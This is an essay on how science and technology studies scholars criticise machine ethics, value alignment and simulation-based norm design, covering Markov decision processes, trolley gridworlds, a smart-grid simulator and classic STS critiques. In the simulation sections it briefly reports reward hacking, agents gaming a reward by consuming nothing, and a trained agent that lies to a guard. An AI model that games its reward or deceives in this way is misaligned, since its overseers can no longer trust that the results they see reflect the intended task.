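# Why science and technology studies scholars distrust machine ethics, value alignment and the use of simulation to design norms

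## What are machine ethics, value alignment and science and technology studies?

Machine ethics is research that tries to give machines moral principles or a procedure for making moral decisions. Value alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in accordance with human values, preferences or intentions. Computer scientists and philosophers do most of the work in both fields, and they usually aim to build a working system, such as a program that reasons about duties or a chatbot that gives answers people approve of. Science and technology studies is the social study of how people make and use scientific knowledge and technologies. Its scholars come from history, sociology, law, anthropology and other disciplines, and they usually study the people who build technologies rather than build them themselves.

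Some of these scholars distrust machine ethics and value alignment, and they are even more wary of choosing a machine's norms by testing them in a simulation. Their reasons rest on ideas about technology that the field had developed by the early 2000s, long before work on aligning chatbots began.

### Machine ethics and value alignment

The science writer Mitchell Waldrop first used the term "machine ethics" in a 1987 magazine article, according to van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. Researchers held a symposium under that name in 2005, and Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson edited the resulting 2011 volume. Susan Anderson described the goal as "to create autonomous ethical machines". Such a machine is usually called an artificial moral agent, by which van Wynsberghe and Robbins mean a robot that can reason about a moral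 situation without a human user's input at the time. Isaac Asimov had explored the idea earlier in fiction, giving his robots three laws to obey and basing his plots on conflicts between those laws.

*Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025) divides the ways of building such an agent into top-down and bottom-up, as Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach proposed in 2005. In a top-down design, programmers write the rules before the machine starts any task. For example, Lavanya Singh put Kant's ethics into a formal logic of obligation that a computer can process. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns what is morally relevant from examples or from trial and error. Allen and his colleagues recommended a hybrid, because rules do not cover cases their author did not foresee and a machine that learns may learn something nobody wanted. Most of this work leaves aside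 whether a machine can be a moral agent in the full sense. Wallach and Allen settled for "functional morality", by which they meant some autonomy and the ability to notice a morally significant situation and choose acceptably in it.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) traces the worry behind value alignment to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell restated the problem as one of giving machines objectives that imperfectly match our own. Engineers meet an everyday version of it in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The program may find a way to score well that defeats the task's purpose, which researchers call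 reward hacking. For chatbots, developers commonly ask people to compare alternative answers and turn the comparisons into the reward.

According to Vishwanath and Slavkovik, machine ethics and value alignment differ mainly in the philosophy they borrow. Machine ethicists start from a moral theory, such as Kant's or utilitarianism, and try to make an agent that follows it. Alignment researchers doubt that people will ever agree on a theory, so they turn to political philosophy and to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Part of alignment research also grew out of fear that AI may threaten humanity, whereas machine ethicists tend to hope that a machine could do good. The two fields overlap. One large survey of alignment lists four aims (robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality), and the last of these is the same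 as machine ethics. Delphi, a model that predicts the moral judgements of American participants, belongs to both fields.

Vishwanath and Slavkovik's comparison is too favourable to alignment in one respect. They treat training on human feedback as a way of collecting an "overlapping consensus", John Rawls's term for principles that people of different convictions can each endorse for their own reasons. But a rater who prefers one answer to another has not endorsed a principle, and the raters may well disagree with each other. The two authors are more persuasive when they argue that somebody still has to decide whose values count, and that developers must also decide when to retrain because values shift over time. They conclude that neither field is closer than the other to securing ethical behaviour.

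### What it means to design a norm into a system

Normative statements concern what ought to happen, such as how fast drivers should go, while descriptive statements concern what does happen, such as how fast they actually go. In *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, Chopra and Singh (2018) likewise distinguish prescriptive norms, which state what an agent ought to do, from descriptive norms, which state what agents normally do. Designing a norm into a system means giving a prescriptive norm a definite form in the system's rules or machinery.

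Chopra and Singh's example is transport by driverless car. Owners, passengers, manufacturers, insurers, road authorities and regulators hold various values, among them safety, privacy and speed. Values do not determine norms, so the parties have to deliberate. One norm they might reach prohibits an owner from operating a car without a certificate of roadworthiness. The manufacturer commits to fitting a device that safely disables a car after more than an hour of uncertified driving, which the owner may override by declaring an emergency. The prohibition is what Chopra and Singh call regulation, in which the designers state the norm and leave the owner free to follow or break it. The device comes closer to what they call regimentation, in which the technology enforces the norm. Someone still had to decide to treat a certificate as evidence of safety and to set the limit at an hour.

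Norms can also fail to protect the values behind them. A manufacturer might listen to passengers' conversations to target advertisements at them, which would violate their privacy without breaking any of the norms on the list.

Some researchers choose or test norms by running them in a model of the world. The model is often a Markov decision process, which represents choice formally in terms of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. "Simulation-based normative design" is a convenient label for this practice.

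### Three commitments in science and technology studies

Scholars in science and technology studies share no single doctrine and openly disagree with one another. Jasanoff (2004), in *States of Knowledge*, describes the field as a mixture of theories and methods with roots in at least seven disciplines. Still, the field's objections to machine ethics and value alignment rest mainly on three commitments.

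One idea in science and technology studies is that artefacts carry social choices. The political theorist Langdon Winner gave the classic statement of this idea, and his best example is a tomato harvester. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine from the late 1940s onwards, and breeders produced hardier (and less tasty) tomatoes to survive its handling. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) reports that it lowered costs by about five to seven dollars a ton. Anyone who looked only at this saving would have approved of the machine, but it cost more than $50,000, a price that suited only very large farms. The number of growers fell from roughly 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Nobody planned this, and Winner cites two researchers who studied the controversy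 and cleared the developers of any such aim. He argues that agricultural research had favoured large growers for decades, so a machine with these effects could pass for a plain technical success.

Winner's more famous example is shakier. He wrote that Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York, made the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses in order to keep poor and black people away from Jones Beach. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to two conversations in a biography of Moses. He objected that American parkways excluded buses and trucks anyway, and that black New Yorkers could reach the beaches by many other routes. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning who had long doubted the story, later compared clearances on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on other parkways of the period and found Moses's bridges substantially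 lower, the Washington Post reports. His measurements fit the alleged motive but do not prove it, and they do not answer Joerges's objection that buses were excluded anyway. Gabriel and Ghazavi repeat the story as fact in their account of value alignment. The commitment does not depend on it, since the harvester example supports the same point without anyone having intended harm.

Scholars in the field have also argued about what the bridges would prove if the story were true. Joerges recounts that the sociologist Steve Woolgar criticised Winner for treating exclusion as the definite effect of the bridges, when any account of what a technology does can be disputed. Bruno Latour held that a thing's power lies in its connections with other things. These differences are a reason to attribute each later objection to the person who made it.

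Science and technology studies is also committed to the view that people make knowledge in particular practices, with particular instruments and conventions. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) starts from the "strong programme" of the sociologist David Bloor, who asked investigators to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Pinch and Bijker compare X-rays, which physicists accept as real, with N-rays, which a French physicist announced in 1903 but which do not exist. Under Bloor's rule, the sociologist must ask in both cases how the claim arose and how people came to accept or reject it, and must look for the answer in social life. The sociologist may not explain belief in X-rays by the rays themselves and belief in N-rays by wishful thinking.

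Pinch and Bijker conclude that scientific knowledge has no special standing among the many kinds of knowledge people have, a view many scientists would reject. A critic of simulation needs only the much weaker claim that a result depends on decisions about what to measure and what to count as success, and that outsiders may examine those decisions even when the result is correct. Jasanoff (2022), in *The Discontents of Truth & Trust in 21st Century America*, adds that each society has its own recognised ways of producing and testing public knowledge, and that experts who ignore them will not win broad acceptance.

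The same method works on machines. In the late nineteenth century, many different contraptions could equally have been called "bicycles", and Pinch and Bijker wanted to know how one of them became the standard design. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* describes their procedure in three stages. The analyst shows that people understood the object in several ways ("interpretive flexibility"), identifies how one version won, and then connects that outcome to the wider society. Lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, *The Social Construction*, list engineers, consumers and opponents of cycling among the groups involved. The best design depended partly on who would ride it, since many people, according to the same notes, thought it improper for women to ride the high-wheeled models.

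The remaining commitment is that technical order and social order come into being together, which Jasanoff calls co-production. She argues that the ways people know and represent the world are inseparable from the ways they choose to live in it. She therefore rejects both the simpler view that nature or technology determines the shape of society and the simpler view that society determines what counts as knowledge. In *Co-production*, a summary of her work, Jasanoff also applies the idea to norms, since societies form their sense of what is and their sense of what ought to be at the same time.

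Her example, in Future Earth's *‘To be inclusive, you need more voices’*, is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the world's governments. She calls it a new body trying to bring a new kind of problem into the world. When scientists describe the climate as a single global system, they also describe a problem that no government can handle alone, and the panel gives governments a place to address it together. The description and the institution support each other. In the same interview, she distinguishes this from a weaker sense of co-production, which only means inviting people to take part so that they will trust the findings. An engineer who consults the public about a robot's rules is practising co-production only in this weaker sense.

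### One abbreviation, two meanings

The two sides use "STS" to mean different things. Gabriel and Ghazavi mean science and technology studies, while Chopra and Singh, like others who study multi-agent systems (systems in which several autonomous programs interact), mean sociotechnical systems. Broadly, a sociotechnical system consists of people, institutions and technical parts that work together and cannot be understood separately. Chopra and Singh use the term more narrowly, for a computational system that captures the norms under which its participants act. They want to formalise the social context itself, rather than only have designers keep it in mind.

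Up to that point they sound much like the critics. They complain that research on ethical machines looks at one agent at a time, and they dismiss opinion surveys about moral dilemmas as "little more than parlor games". Yet their remedy is to turn social life into a formal specification, which is the very step the critics want to examine, so two researchers who both recommend "an STS approach" can mean opposite things by it.

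### The dispute and the evidence for it

Before a machine can make a moral decision, engineers have to divide the situation into units it can process. Critics call this discretisation and object that it may discard what mattered. They also object that people often have to rearrange a domain before a machine can act in it. A domain is a sphere of activity with its own purpose, such as medicine or road transport, and once rearranged it may no longer be the activity the machine was meant to serve. Critics also question simulation as evidence for a norm, because the modellers choose what the simulated world contains. Engineers have replies to each of these points, but the two communities rarely work together and often don't address each other's arguments.

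The evidence that scholars "distrust" this work consists of published arguments and case studies. *Introduction*, Marshall and Cupitt's editorial to a journal issue on technology and ethics, gives a fair idea of the case studies. The contributors studied a village in New South Wales that open-cut coal mining is dismantling, businesses in a nearby coal region, and a fight over the development of a bay in Bali. They describe how people there struggle over which future would be good, and they prescribe no new ethics. None of the cases concerns AI. Case studies can show in detail how something happened in one place, but they are poor at showing how often it happens. Articles by critics record those critics' reasons, but they don't show what most of the field believes.

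Some of the bluntest criticism comes from outside science and technology studies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, writing as robot ethicists, want no artificial moral agents on the market until machine ethicists give good reasons for building them. Much of their argument relies on the difference between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, but its trainers only make sure it is safe and don't expect it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works where lives are at stake, but the human operator still decides what to do. If the aim is to prevent harm, they argue, engineers should make machines safe, as they do with lawn mowers, and drop the word "moral". A scholar of co-production could accept this argument and still ask how the operator's judgement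 changes once a machine is assessing the caller's breathing.

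## How do researchers use simulation to design machines that follow norms?

Researchers who want a machine to follow a norm usually begin by building a model of some small part of the world, rather than by testing the machine among people. They have a program act in the model thousands of times and examine what it does. The model may be a grid of squares with a trolley on it, or a neighbourhood of a hundred buildings sharing electricity. Most work on learning agents uses one mathematical form, the Markov decision process, and both the engineers' claims and the critics' objections depend on what researchers include in it.

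### The Markov decision process

In a Markov decision process, the states are the situations the model distinguishes, and the actions are what the agent can do in them. The transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and each step earns a numerical reward. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and the action (Knoks and Slavkovik 2026, *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*). This is the Markov property, which gives the model its name. If something in the past still matters, such as a promise, the designer has to include it in the description of the present state.

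A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …]

E stands for the average over all possible chance outcomes, R₀ is the reward for the first step, R₁ is the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that how a designer discounts rewards probably has ethical implications, because it affects how much priority the present has over the future. In reinforcement learning, the program usually starts without the probabilities or the rewards, and has to estimate from its own trials how much reward each action brings in the long run.

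Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer by two routes. The short route takes 2 minutes and disturbs one person, who has to step off a narrow pavement. The long route takes 5 minutes and disturbs nobody. The designer sets

reward = −time − w × disturbance

so the short route earns −2 − w and the long route earns −5. The two are equal when w = 3. If w is lower than that, the best policy is the short route, and if it is higher, the best policy is the long one. The weight w is an exchange rate: it is the number of minutes' delay the designer will accept to spare one person one disturbance.

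Simulation can improve this decision. If a thousand simulated trips show that the pavement is empty half the time, the short route earns −2 − 0.5w on average, and the choice flips at w = 6 instead of 3. A designer who had settled on w = 4 should now send the robot the short way, which she could not have known without the trips or a good guess about the pavement. But the trips don't show whether 4 was the right number. The program would find the best route just as efficiently if w were 0 or 400. Ecoffet and Lehman make the same point about multi-objective reinforcement learning, a family of methods for pursuing several goals at once. These methods find the set of efficient trade-offs, but somebody still has to choose which one to deploy.

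A designer can try to avoid choosing w by having the program infer it from people's behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. In a cooperative variant, the person actively teaches the machine. If a human courier takes the long route when she can see someone on the pavement ahead, the program can infer that her w is at least 3, but not whether it is 4 or 40. The inferred value is also only the courier's, and the person on the pavement may have a different one.

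### Trolley problems on a grid

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to hit several people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will hit one. Ecoffet and Lehman, working at Uber's AI laboratory, turned the problem into a "gridworld", a small board on which the agent moves from square to square. The trolley moves one square to the right at each step. If the agent is standing on the switch when the trolley reaches the fork, the trolley turns off and hits a bystander. In other versions, the agent can push a large man onto the track, but may have to lie to a guard to reach him. In others, it can set off a "doomsday" that harms a great many people.

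Researchers have used simulation to study what an agent should do when its designer is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets its own reward function, and the designer gives each theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. In this set-up, utilitarianism counts every harm, while deontology, which judges actions by rules, counts only harms the agent causes and treats pushing a man in front of a trolley as worse than flipping a switch to divert it.

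Multiplying each theory's score by its credence and adding the results fails because the theories have no common unit. The table shows Ecoffet and Lehman's scores for a version with three choices, with ten people on the main track and two on the side track. The remaining columns show the results if the designer gives both theories equal credence and treats the problem as a single choice.

| Choice | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Average | Average with deontology × 10 | Variance vote |
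|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −2.5 | −20.5 | −0.27 |
| Switch to the track with two people | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −6 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −0.21 |

If the agent takes a plain average of the scores, it flips the switch. If all of deontology's scores are multiplied by ten, the agent stands still and ten people are hit, even though deontology still recommends the same option and its relative preferences are unchanged. VentureBeat, reporting on the preprint, also noted that the result depended on whether the researchers scaled deontology by 1 or by 10.

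Ecoffet and Lehman therefore tried treating the theories as voters, a method they call Nash voting. Each theory gets the same budget of votes, which the agent weights by its credence in that theory, and the theories are trained against one another until each has learned to cast its votes to best effect. In a single trolley problem, the best tactic is always to cast every vote for the favourite option, so the theory with the higher credence wins outright, whether two people or a hundred are on the track. In the three-way version, the agent almost never chooses the compromise of flipping the switch.

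Variance voting prevents tactical voting. The program subtracts each theory's average score and divides by the spread of its scores, so multiplying a theory's scores by ten makes no difference. It finds the compromise, as the last column shows, but the doomsday version exposes a different fault. Doomsday is never the best option under either theory, but utilitarianism scores it at −300 and deontology at only −10. Including it widens the spread of utilitarianism's scores, which weakens its vote on everything else and in many cases changes the outcome from switching to doing nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman trace this to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that a deterministic voting rule can't always respect unanimous preferences and always ignore irrelevant options without making one voter a dictator. They decline to name a best method and expect the right one to depend on the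 domain.

This is a result about ethics, and it came from having to write the problem down precisely. Another finding would have been hard to predict from moral philosophy. VentureBeat describes agents trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, that often lied to the guard and then didn't push the man, which made the lie pointless. The algorithm had estimated the value of lying as if the theory that favoured it would also determine the next move. A designer would want to know about this before deploying the agent.

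The numbers that decide the outcome still come from outside the simulation, as the robot's w did, but there are now several of them. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that the credences could come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. They themselves chose the −4 for pushing the man.

### Sharing electricity in a simulated neighbourhood

Some machine ethicists share their critics' dislike of trolley problems. In the chapter *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain* of his doctoral thesis, Rémy Chaput argues that philosophers devised the trolley problem to bring out the difference between killing and letting die, and that it is an unrealistic test for a machine. Most situations with something ethical at stake are not dilemmas. For example, an agent probably shouldn't take more electricity than it needs, even when there is plenty. Chaput wanted an environment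 where both easy and hard cases arise in the ordinary course of events, so with an energy company's help he built a simulator of a smart grid, an electricity network that coordinates its users' behaviour.

Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, used the simulator to test two learning algorithms, QSOM and QDSOM. The smaller simulation has 26 agents (20 households, five offices and a school) and the larger has 100. The agents' electricity needs come from a public dataset of US consumption. At every step, each agent receives 11 numbers, such as the hour and the charge in its battery, and outputs six, such as how much electricity to draw from the grid and how much to sell. Because these quantities vary continuously, the agent cannot keep a separate record for every possibility. QSOM uses one self-organising map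 to sort the inputs into 144 typical situations and another to sort the outputs into nine typical actions. It can then keep a table of 1,296 entries estimating how good each action is in each situation. QDSOM, a variant, is designed to reorganise its categories faster after a sudden change.

The reward functions encode the ethical aims. One measures how far an agent contributes to equality of comfort across the neighbourhood, by comparing the actual distribution with what it would have been without that agent. Others reward the agent for avoiding over-consumption or for its own comfort. Two more combine these last two aims, one through a weighted sum and the other through multiplication, and they can score the same household very differently. Suppose a household adds little to over-consumption (a score of 0.9) but is cold (a comfort score of 0.1). A weighted sum, with 0.8 on over-consumption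 and 0.2 on comfort, gives it 0.74, while multiplying the two scores gives 0.09.

Chaput and colleagues were particularly interested in whether agents could adapt to changing morals. In their harder test, the reward depended only on over-consumption for the first 2,000 steps, then also on equality, and after 6,000 steps on comfort as well. With 26 agents and a full year of seasonal variation, QSOM averaged 0.89 on this test over ten runs, QDSOM 0.84, and the well-known algorithms DDPG and MADDPG 0.77 and 0.63. QSOM also did best in most of the other settings.

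These scores are averages of the reward, so they measure how well the agents obtained what the formula rewards. An agent that can adjust without restarting its training has a practical advantage. But agents can score well in odd ways. The researchers note that an agent can satisfy the over-consumption function by consuming nothing, which is why they combined it with others. Similarly, a neighbourhood can score perfectly on equality of comfort if everyone is equally uncomfortable. The designers also change the simulation's morals at step 2,000 by swapping one formula for another. In a real society, people's views about what neighbours owe each other change without anyone announcing a new formula, and people disagree for a long time about whether there is one.

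Chaput acknowledges in the thesis that the team cast themselves as "almighty" designers who chose the values without consulting users or other stakeholders, and that a real deployment would require that discussion. Later in the thesis, the agents ask users how to settle conflicts between values and learn from the answers. This reduces the designers' power over w, although they still decide which values can come into conflict.

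### What the surveys count

For *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched seven databases for work that combines the two fields and found 605 candidates published before January 2024. They give the number of papers they kept as 62 in one place and 48 in another, so any totals are approximate. The number of papers published each year had risen steadily since 2020.

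Vishwanath and colleagues' tables list 22 papers that build the ethics into the reward function, far more than alter any other part of the algorithm. Thirteen papers take their ethics from human judgements or demonstrations, 12 from rules, 11 from consequences and four from virtue ethics, while five leave the source unspecified. The figure for consequences is partly an artefact, because Vishwanath and colleagues counted a paper as consequentialist when it did not explicitly mention rules or norms. They remark that most papers don't state their ethics.

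Their classification of test environments shows how small most of these worlds are:

| Environment | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moving about with conflicting goals or values | 10 | A Pac-Man that must not eat ghosts |
| Sharing resources fairly | 7 | Foraging agents that can share or steal |
| Forbidden or preferred states | 6 | A grid with squares the agent must avoid |
| Fairly sophisticated simulation | 2 | Chaput's smart grid; a financial market |
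| Other | 10 | A patient's consent to treatment |

Few research groups used the same environment, so they generally compared an "ethical" agent with one that had no ethics built in, which is easy to beat, and hardly ever with a rival ethical design. Vishwanath and colleagues add that many of the grids with forbidden squares are hard to recognise as ethical problems, and they urge researchers to report whose ethics they have assumed. Measures of success vary with the environment. In the sharing games, researchers usually measure whether the community can support all its members, and elsewhere they report the reward obtained.

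Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, cover a wider field that includes logic-based systems. They divide evaluation into computational efficiency and ethical performance, and assess ethical performance against either a normative standard or people's actual judgments. Their examples, which they do not claim are exhaustive, include seven systems that rely on act utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences) and four that rely on Kant's categorical imperative. Nine draw on surveys of the general public, including the Moral Machine, and only three draw on experts.

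Knoks and Slavkovik, who want to make machine ethics more rigorous, ask the more basic question of what entitles anyone to call a trained policy moral. In an early experiment, "Cake or Death", an agent does not know whether baking people a cake or killing them is ethical. It learns to ask first, which its designers call sensible. But the model contains a state in which killing three people earns a reward of 3, while baking in the other state earns 1, so killing is right in the killing state by the experiment's own definitions. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the "constraints" learned by the Pac-Man that spares ghosts mix points for winning with penalties for eating ghosts, so no part of the reward stands for morality alone.

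They object less to a group of studies by Rodriguez-Soto and others, which give each value its own reward function and rank the values. The agent satisfies the top value as far as it can, then the next. But the ranking is the same in every situation, whereas people who would break a promise to save a drowning child would keep it when less was at stake. All these objections come from inside the field. They concern what the reward means, so more training would not resolve them.

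### Comparing norms by their effects on a society

In the experiments described so far, the designer fixes the reward and the agents adapt to it. Another approach tests the norms themselves. Researchers fill a model with agents, impose one set of norms, run the model and record what happens to each agent. They then repeat the run with a different set of norms.

*New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) sets out an agenda for this work. Munindar Singh, whose norms for driverless cars appeared earlier, is a co-author. Developers would first ask stakeholders about their goals and which values they put first, then write a specification that includes norms. They would check the specification by formal verification, which uses logic to establish whether it satisfies the stakeholders' requirements, and by simulation, which lets stakeholders see what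 would probably happen if certain kinds of people used the system.

Their example is an agent that decides how loudly a phone should ring. One specification favours safety over privacy, so the phone rings aloud whenever a family member calls. Another balances the two according to where the user is. Verification might reveal the bias in the first specification, and simulation would also show how that bias affects a particular person. If the user travels constantly and spends the day in meetings, the phone would ring aloud more often, break the norms of more meeting rooms and attract more sanctions from other people's agents, while someone who works alone at home might never notice the difference.

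To compare whole societies, the researchers also need a standard, which Murukannaiah and colleagues call a systemic ethical posture. A utilitarian posture maximises total welfare, and an egalitarian one minimises the disparity between people. Suppose a town simulates two norms for its delivery robots. If all the robots must keep to one street, they disturb one resident nine times a day and two others never. If they must spread out over three streets, they disturb each of the three residents four times a day. A utilitarian prefers the single street, because nine disturbances are fewer than 12, while an egalitarian prefers three streets, because the robots then disturb everyone equally. Nobody could have worked out these counts from the text of the norms alone, so the simulation is useful, but the town still has to choose a posture.

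Murukannaiah and colleagues recognise this, so their agenda also calls for methods of negotiation between stakeholders with conflicting requirements. Their paper makes proposals and reports no experiments. It shows what the simulations are supposed to do for the people who will live under a norm, but not how well they do it.

### Societies of language models

In both approaches, a programmer has to decide in advance what the simulated people can do. With a large language model, the researcher instead describes a character and a situation in ordinary language, and the model generates what the character says or does next. Researchers can then have many such agents talk to each other, and see whether they follow an imposed norm or develop one when none is imposed.

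In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired language-model agents and had each choose a name from a list. Agents were rewarded if their choices matched and penalized if they didn't, and each had access only to its own recent encounters. Whole populations nevertheless settled on a single name. Some names won far more often than expected by chance, even where individual agents had shown no preference between them at the start. A committed minority could also push a settled population to a new convention.

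The bias is the most important finding for anyone who hopes to design norms this way. Testing agents one at a time would have missed it, which is a good argument for simulating groups. But it also means that the norm that "emerges" may come partly from the language model, and not only from the situation the researcher meant to study. The game is also much simpler than agreeing on a moral norm. It does not matter which name wins, and every agent gains from agreement, whereas the owners and passengers of driverless cars want different things. The results concern how populations of models behave, and using the models as simulated respondents in place of people requires the further assumption that people would behave in the same way.

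### Why researchers prefer to start with a model

Researchers use simulation partly because reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, and no one could justify letting an agent hit real people while it learns not to. Vishwanath and colleagues describe a branch of the field, safe reinforcement learning, that tries to keep an agent's behaviour acceptable even during training, but most agents are trained without such safeguards. A trial that withheld electricity from some households to test whether an algorithm shared it fairly would need their consent, and perhaps shouldn't go ahead even with it.

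Hard cases are also rare. As Chaput observes in his thesis, people are not always short of energy, and driving does not usually put their lives in danger. An agent that learned only from daily life might meet its first serious conflict of values only after years of use. In a simulation, researchers can create such a conflict whenever they want and vary one thing at a time, as Ecoffet and Lehman did with the number of people on the track.

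Simulation also lets researchers repeat an experiment many times. Chaput and colleagues ran four algorithms ten times in each of 28 settings, for a total of 1,120 runs. They could attribute a difference in scores to the algorithm because the simulated neighbourhood was otherwise the same. They could not have rerun the same year in a real neighbourhood. Ecoffet and Lehman propose using repetition to train an agent in simulation under a wide range of credences, so that designers who change their minds about ethics can adjust the deployed agent without retraining it.

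Simulation can also help people work out what they want. Chaput suggests that users might try out different preferences in the simulated grid, see how each affects their neighbours, and reconsider. Similarly, someone who had set w at 1 might raise it after watching the simulated robot force the same pedestrian off the pavement every morning for a year. Chaput did not have time to build this and leaves it for future work.

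## What is lost when a social situation is divided into states, actions and rewards?

The designer of the delivery robot had to choose w, the number of minutes of delay she would accept to avoid disturbing one person once. She had already decided to count every disturbance equally. A teenager who hops off the kerb adds one to the total, and so does a wheelchair user who can't get off it and has to turn back.

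Suppose w is 4 and the robot meets someone on half its trips. The short route scores −2 − 0.5 × 4 = −4, which is better than −5 for the long route. Then suppose that one pedestrian in ten uses a wheelchair, and that the designer, if asked, would set the penalty for blocking that person at 40. The average penalty for a disturbance becomes 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 7.6, the short route scores −5.8, and the robot should take the long route. The result changes because the designer now counts blocking a wheelchair user separately from disturbing other pedestrians, for whom the penalty is still 4. More simulated trips would not have led the program to this result, because it can compare outcomes only by the features in its reward.

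The critics' argument about discretisation generalises the example:

1. A program that optimises needs fixed units: the situations it can distinguish, the actions it can take and a number for each outcome.
2. What people do gets its meaning from the context, and the people involved go on interpreting it as they act.
3. Events that fall under the same unit may therefore differ in ways that matter morally, and whoever chooses the units decides which differences count.
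4. So the choice of units settles some normative questions before any optimisation begins.

This argument combines the work of writers who studied photocopiers, office software, hospital records and courts, few of whom had moral machines in mind. The much stronger claim that no list of units could ever be good enough is not part of this argument and needs its own support.

### Plans, grammars of action and categories

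Critics who say that action gets its meaning from context often draw on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. For her doctoral research at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, she studied people trying to work a photocopier with the help of a computer program. *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) calls the resulting book a landmark among principled challenges to AI and cognitive science. Researchers in those fields assumed that a plan comes before an action and prescribes it at any level of detail. Suchman argued instead that plans derive from "situated action", which is what people do in the circumstances they find themselves in. *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv* (Svein, 2023), a set of University of Oslo lecture notes, quotes her comparison of a plan to a map, which helps travellers but does not control their movements.

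A courier may plan to ring the bell, hand over the parcel and get a signature. If a child answers the door in tears, the courier will do something else, and she doesn't need a rule for crying children to see that she should. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, argued that every context is open-ended in this way and that people work out what matters as they go. People do this easily in practical life, but Suchman called it an "intractable problem" for any project that must fix in advance what a standard description, such as an instruction, will mean in a real situation.

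*Surveillance and capture* (1994), by the computer scientist Philip Agre, contrasts two ways of thinking about privacy. People who worry about surveillance imagine a watcher, such as Big Brother. The other model, "capture", is based on language. Developers reorganise an activity so that a computer can track it in real time, using what Agre calls a grammar of action, which limits the behaviour the computer will recognise. The courier's handheld device might offer "delivered", "refused" and "nobody home". If she leaves the parcel with a neighbour and sits with the child until his mother returns, she still has to press one of the three, and the device records a slow delivery. *Changing Places* (Agre, 2001) presents capture as the traditional method of systems analysts, who reorganised work so that a computer could get the information it needed. Agre thought designers would find it hard to do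 without this method, and he warned that portable devices designed in other ways would face difficult trade-offs.

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star made a similar argument about categories in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). They held that every category favours some point of view and silences another, and that this is unavoidable and not bad in itself, but still an ethical choice. One of their cases is a classification of nursing work that American nurses drew up so that hospitals would recognise what nurses do. The list included humour, which can be part of good care, but it is hard to say when a nurse has used it or for how long. A hospital that can count such things can also use the counts to monitor its nurses.

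A Markov decision process, the formal model of choice described earlier, includes both a classification (the list of states) and a grammar of action (the list of actions). Suchman's criticism of plans fits it less well, because the plans she had in mind prescribed a course of action in advance, whereas a policy picks an action for each state as it arises. An agent can therefore respond to an unexpected obstacle, but only if the obstacle changes which state the agent is in. Reinforcement learning thus answers part of her objection, but the rest applies to how the states are defined.

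### Five abstraction traps

Critics inside computer science have turned these ideas into advice for engineers. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) wrote *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* for researchers who try to make machine learning fair. The team includes computer scientists and a sociologist, and they write from their own experience of this work. They place themselves in a line of critics that includes Suchman and Agre, and describe five "traps" that designers fall into when they leave out the social context.

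| Trap | The designer's mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that decides the outcome | A risk score for bail carries a guarantee of fairness, but judges don't always follow it |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a setting with different concerns | The same method predicts loan default and reoffending |
| Formalism | Taking a mathematical definition for the whole of a social concept | A dismissal may be legal or illegal depending on the employer's reason |
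| Ripple effect | Overlooking how people respond to the tool | Judges who see risk scores may give more weight to dangerousness than to rehabilitation |
| Solutionism | Never asking whether to build the tool | A team keeps refining a risk score for a court that might do better without one |

A hypothetical example shows how much the framing trap can matter. Suppose a scoring system recommends detaining 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two racial groups, so its designers can truthfully say that it treats the groups equally. Judges follow every recommendation to detain, but they overrule one in ten recommendations to release in the first group and three in ten in the second. They therefore detain 37 of every 100 defendants in the first group and 51 in the second. The designers' claim is true of the scoring system, but defendants can infer little from it about what will happen to them.

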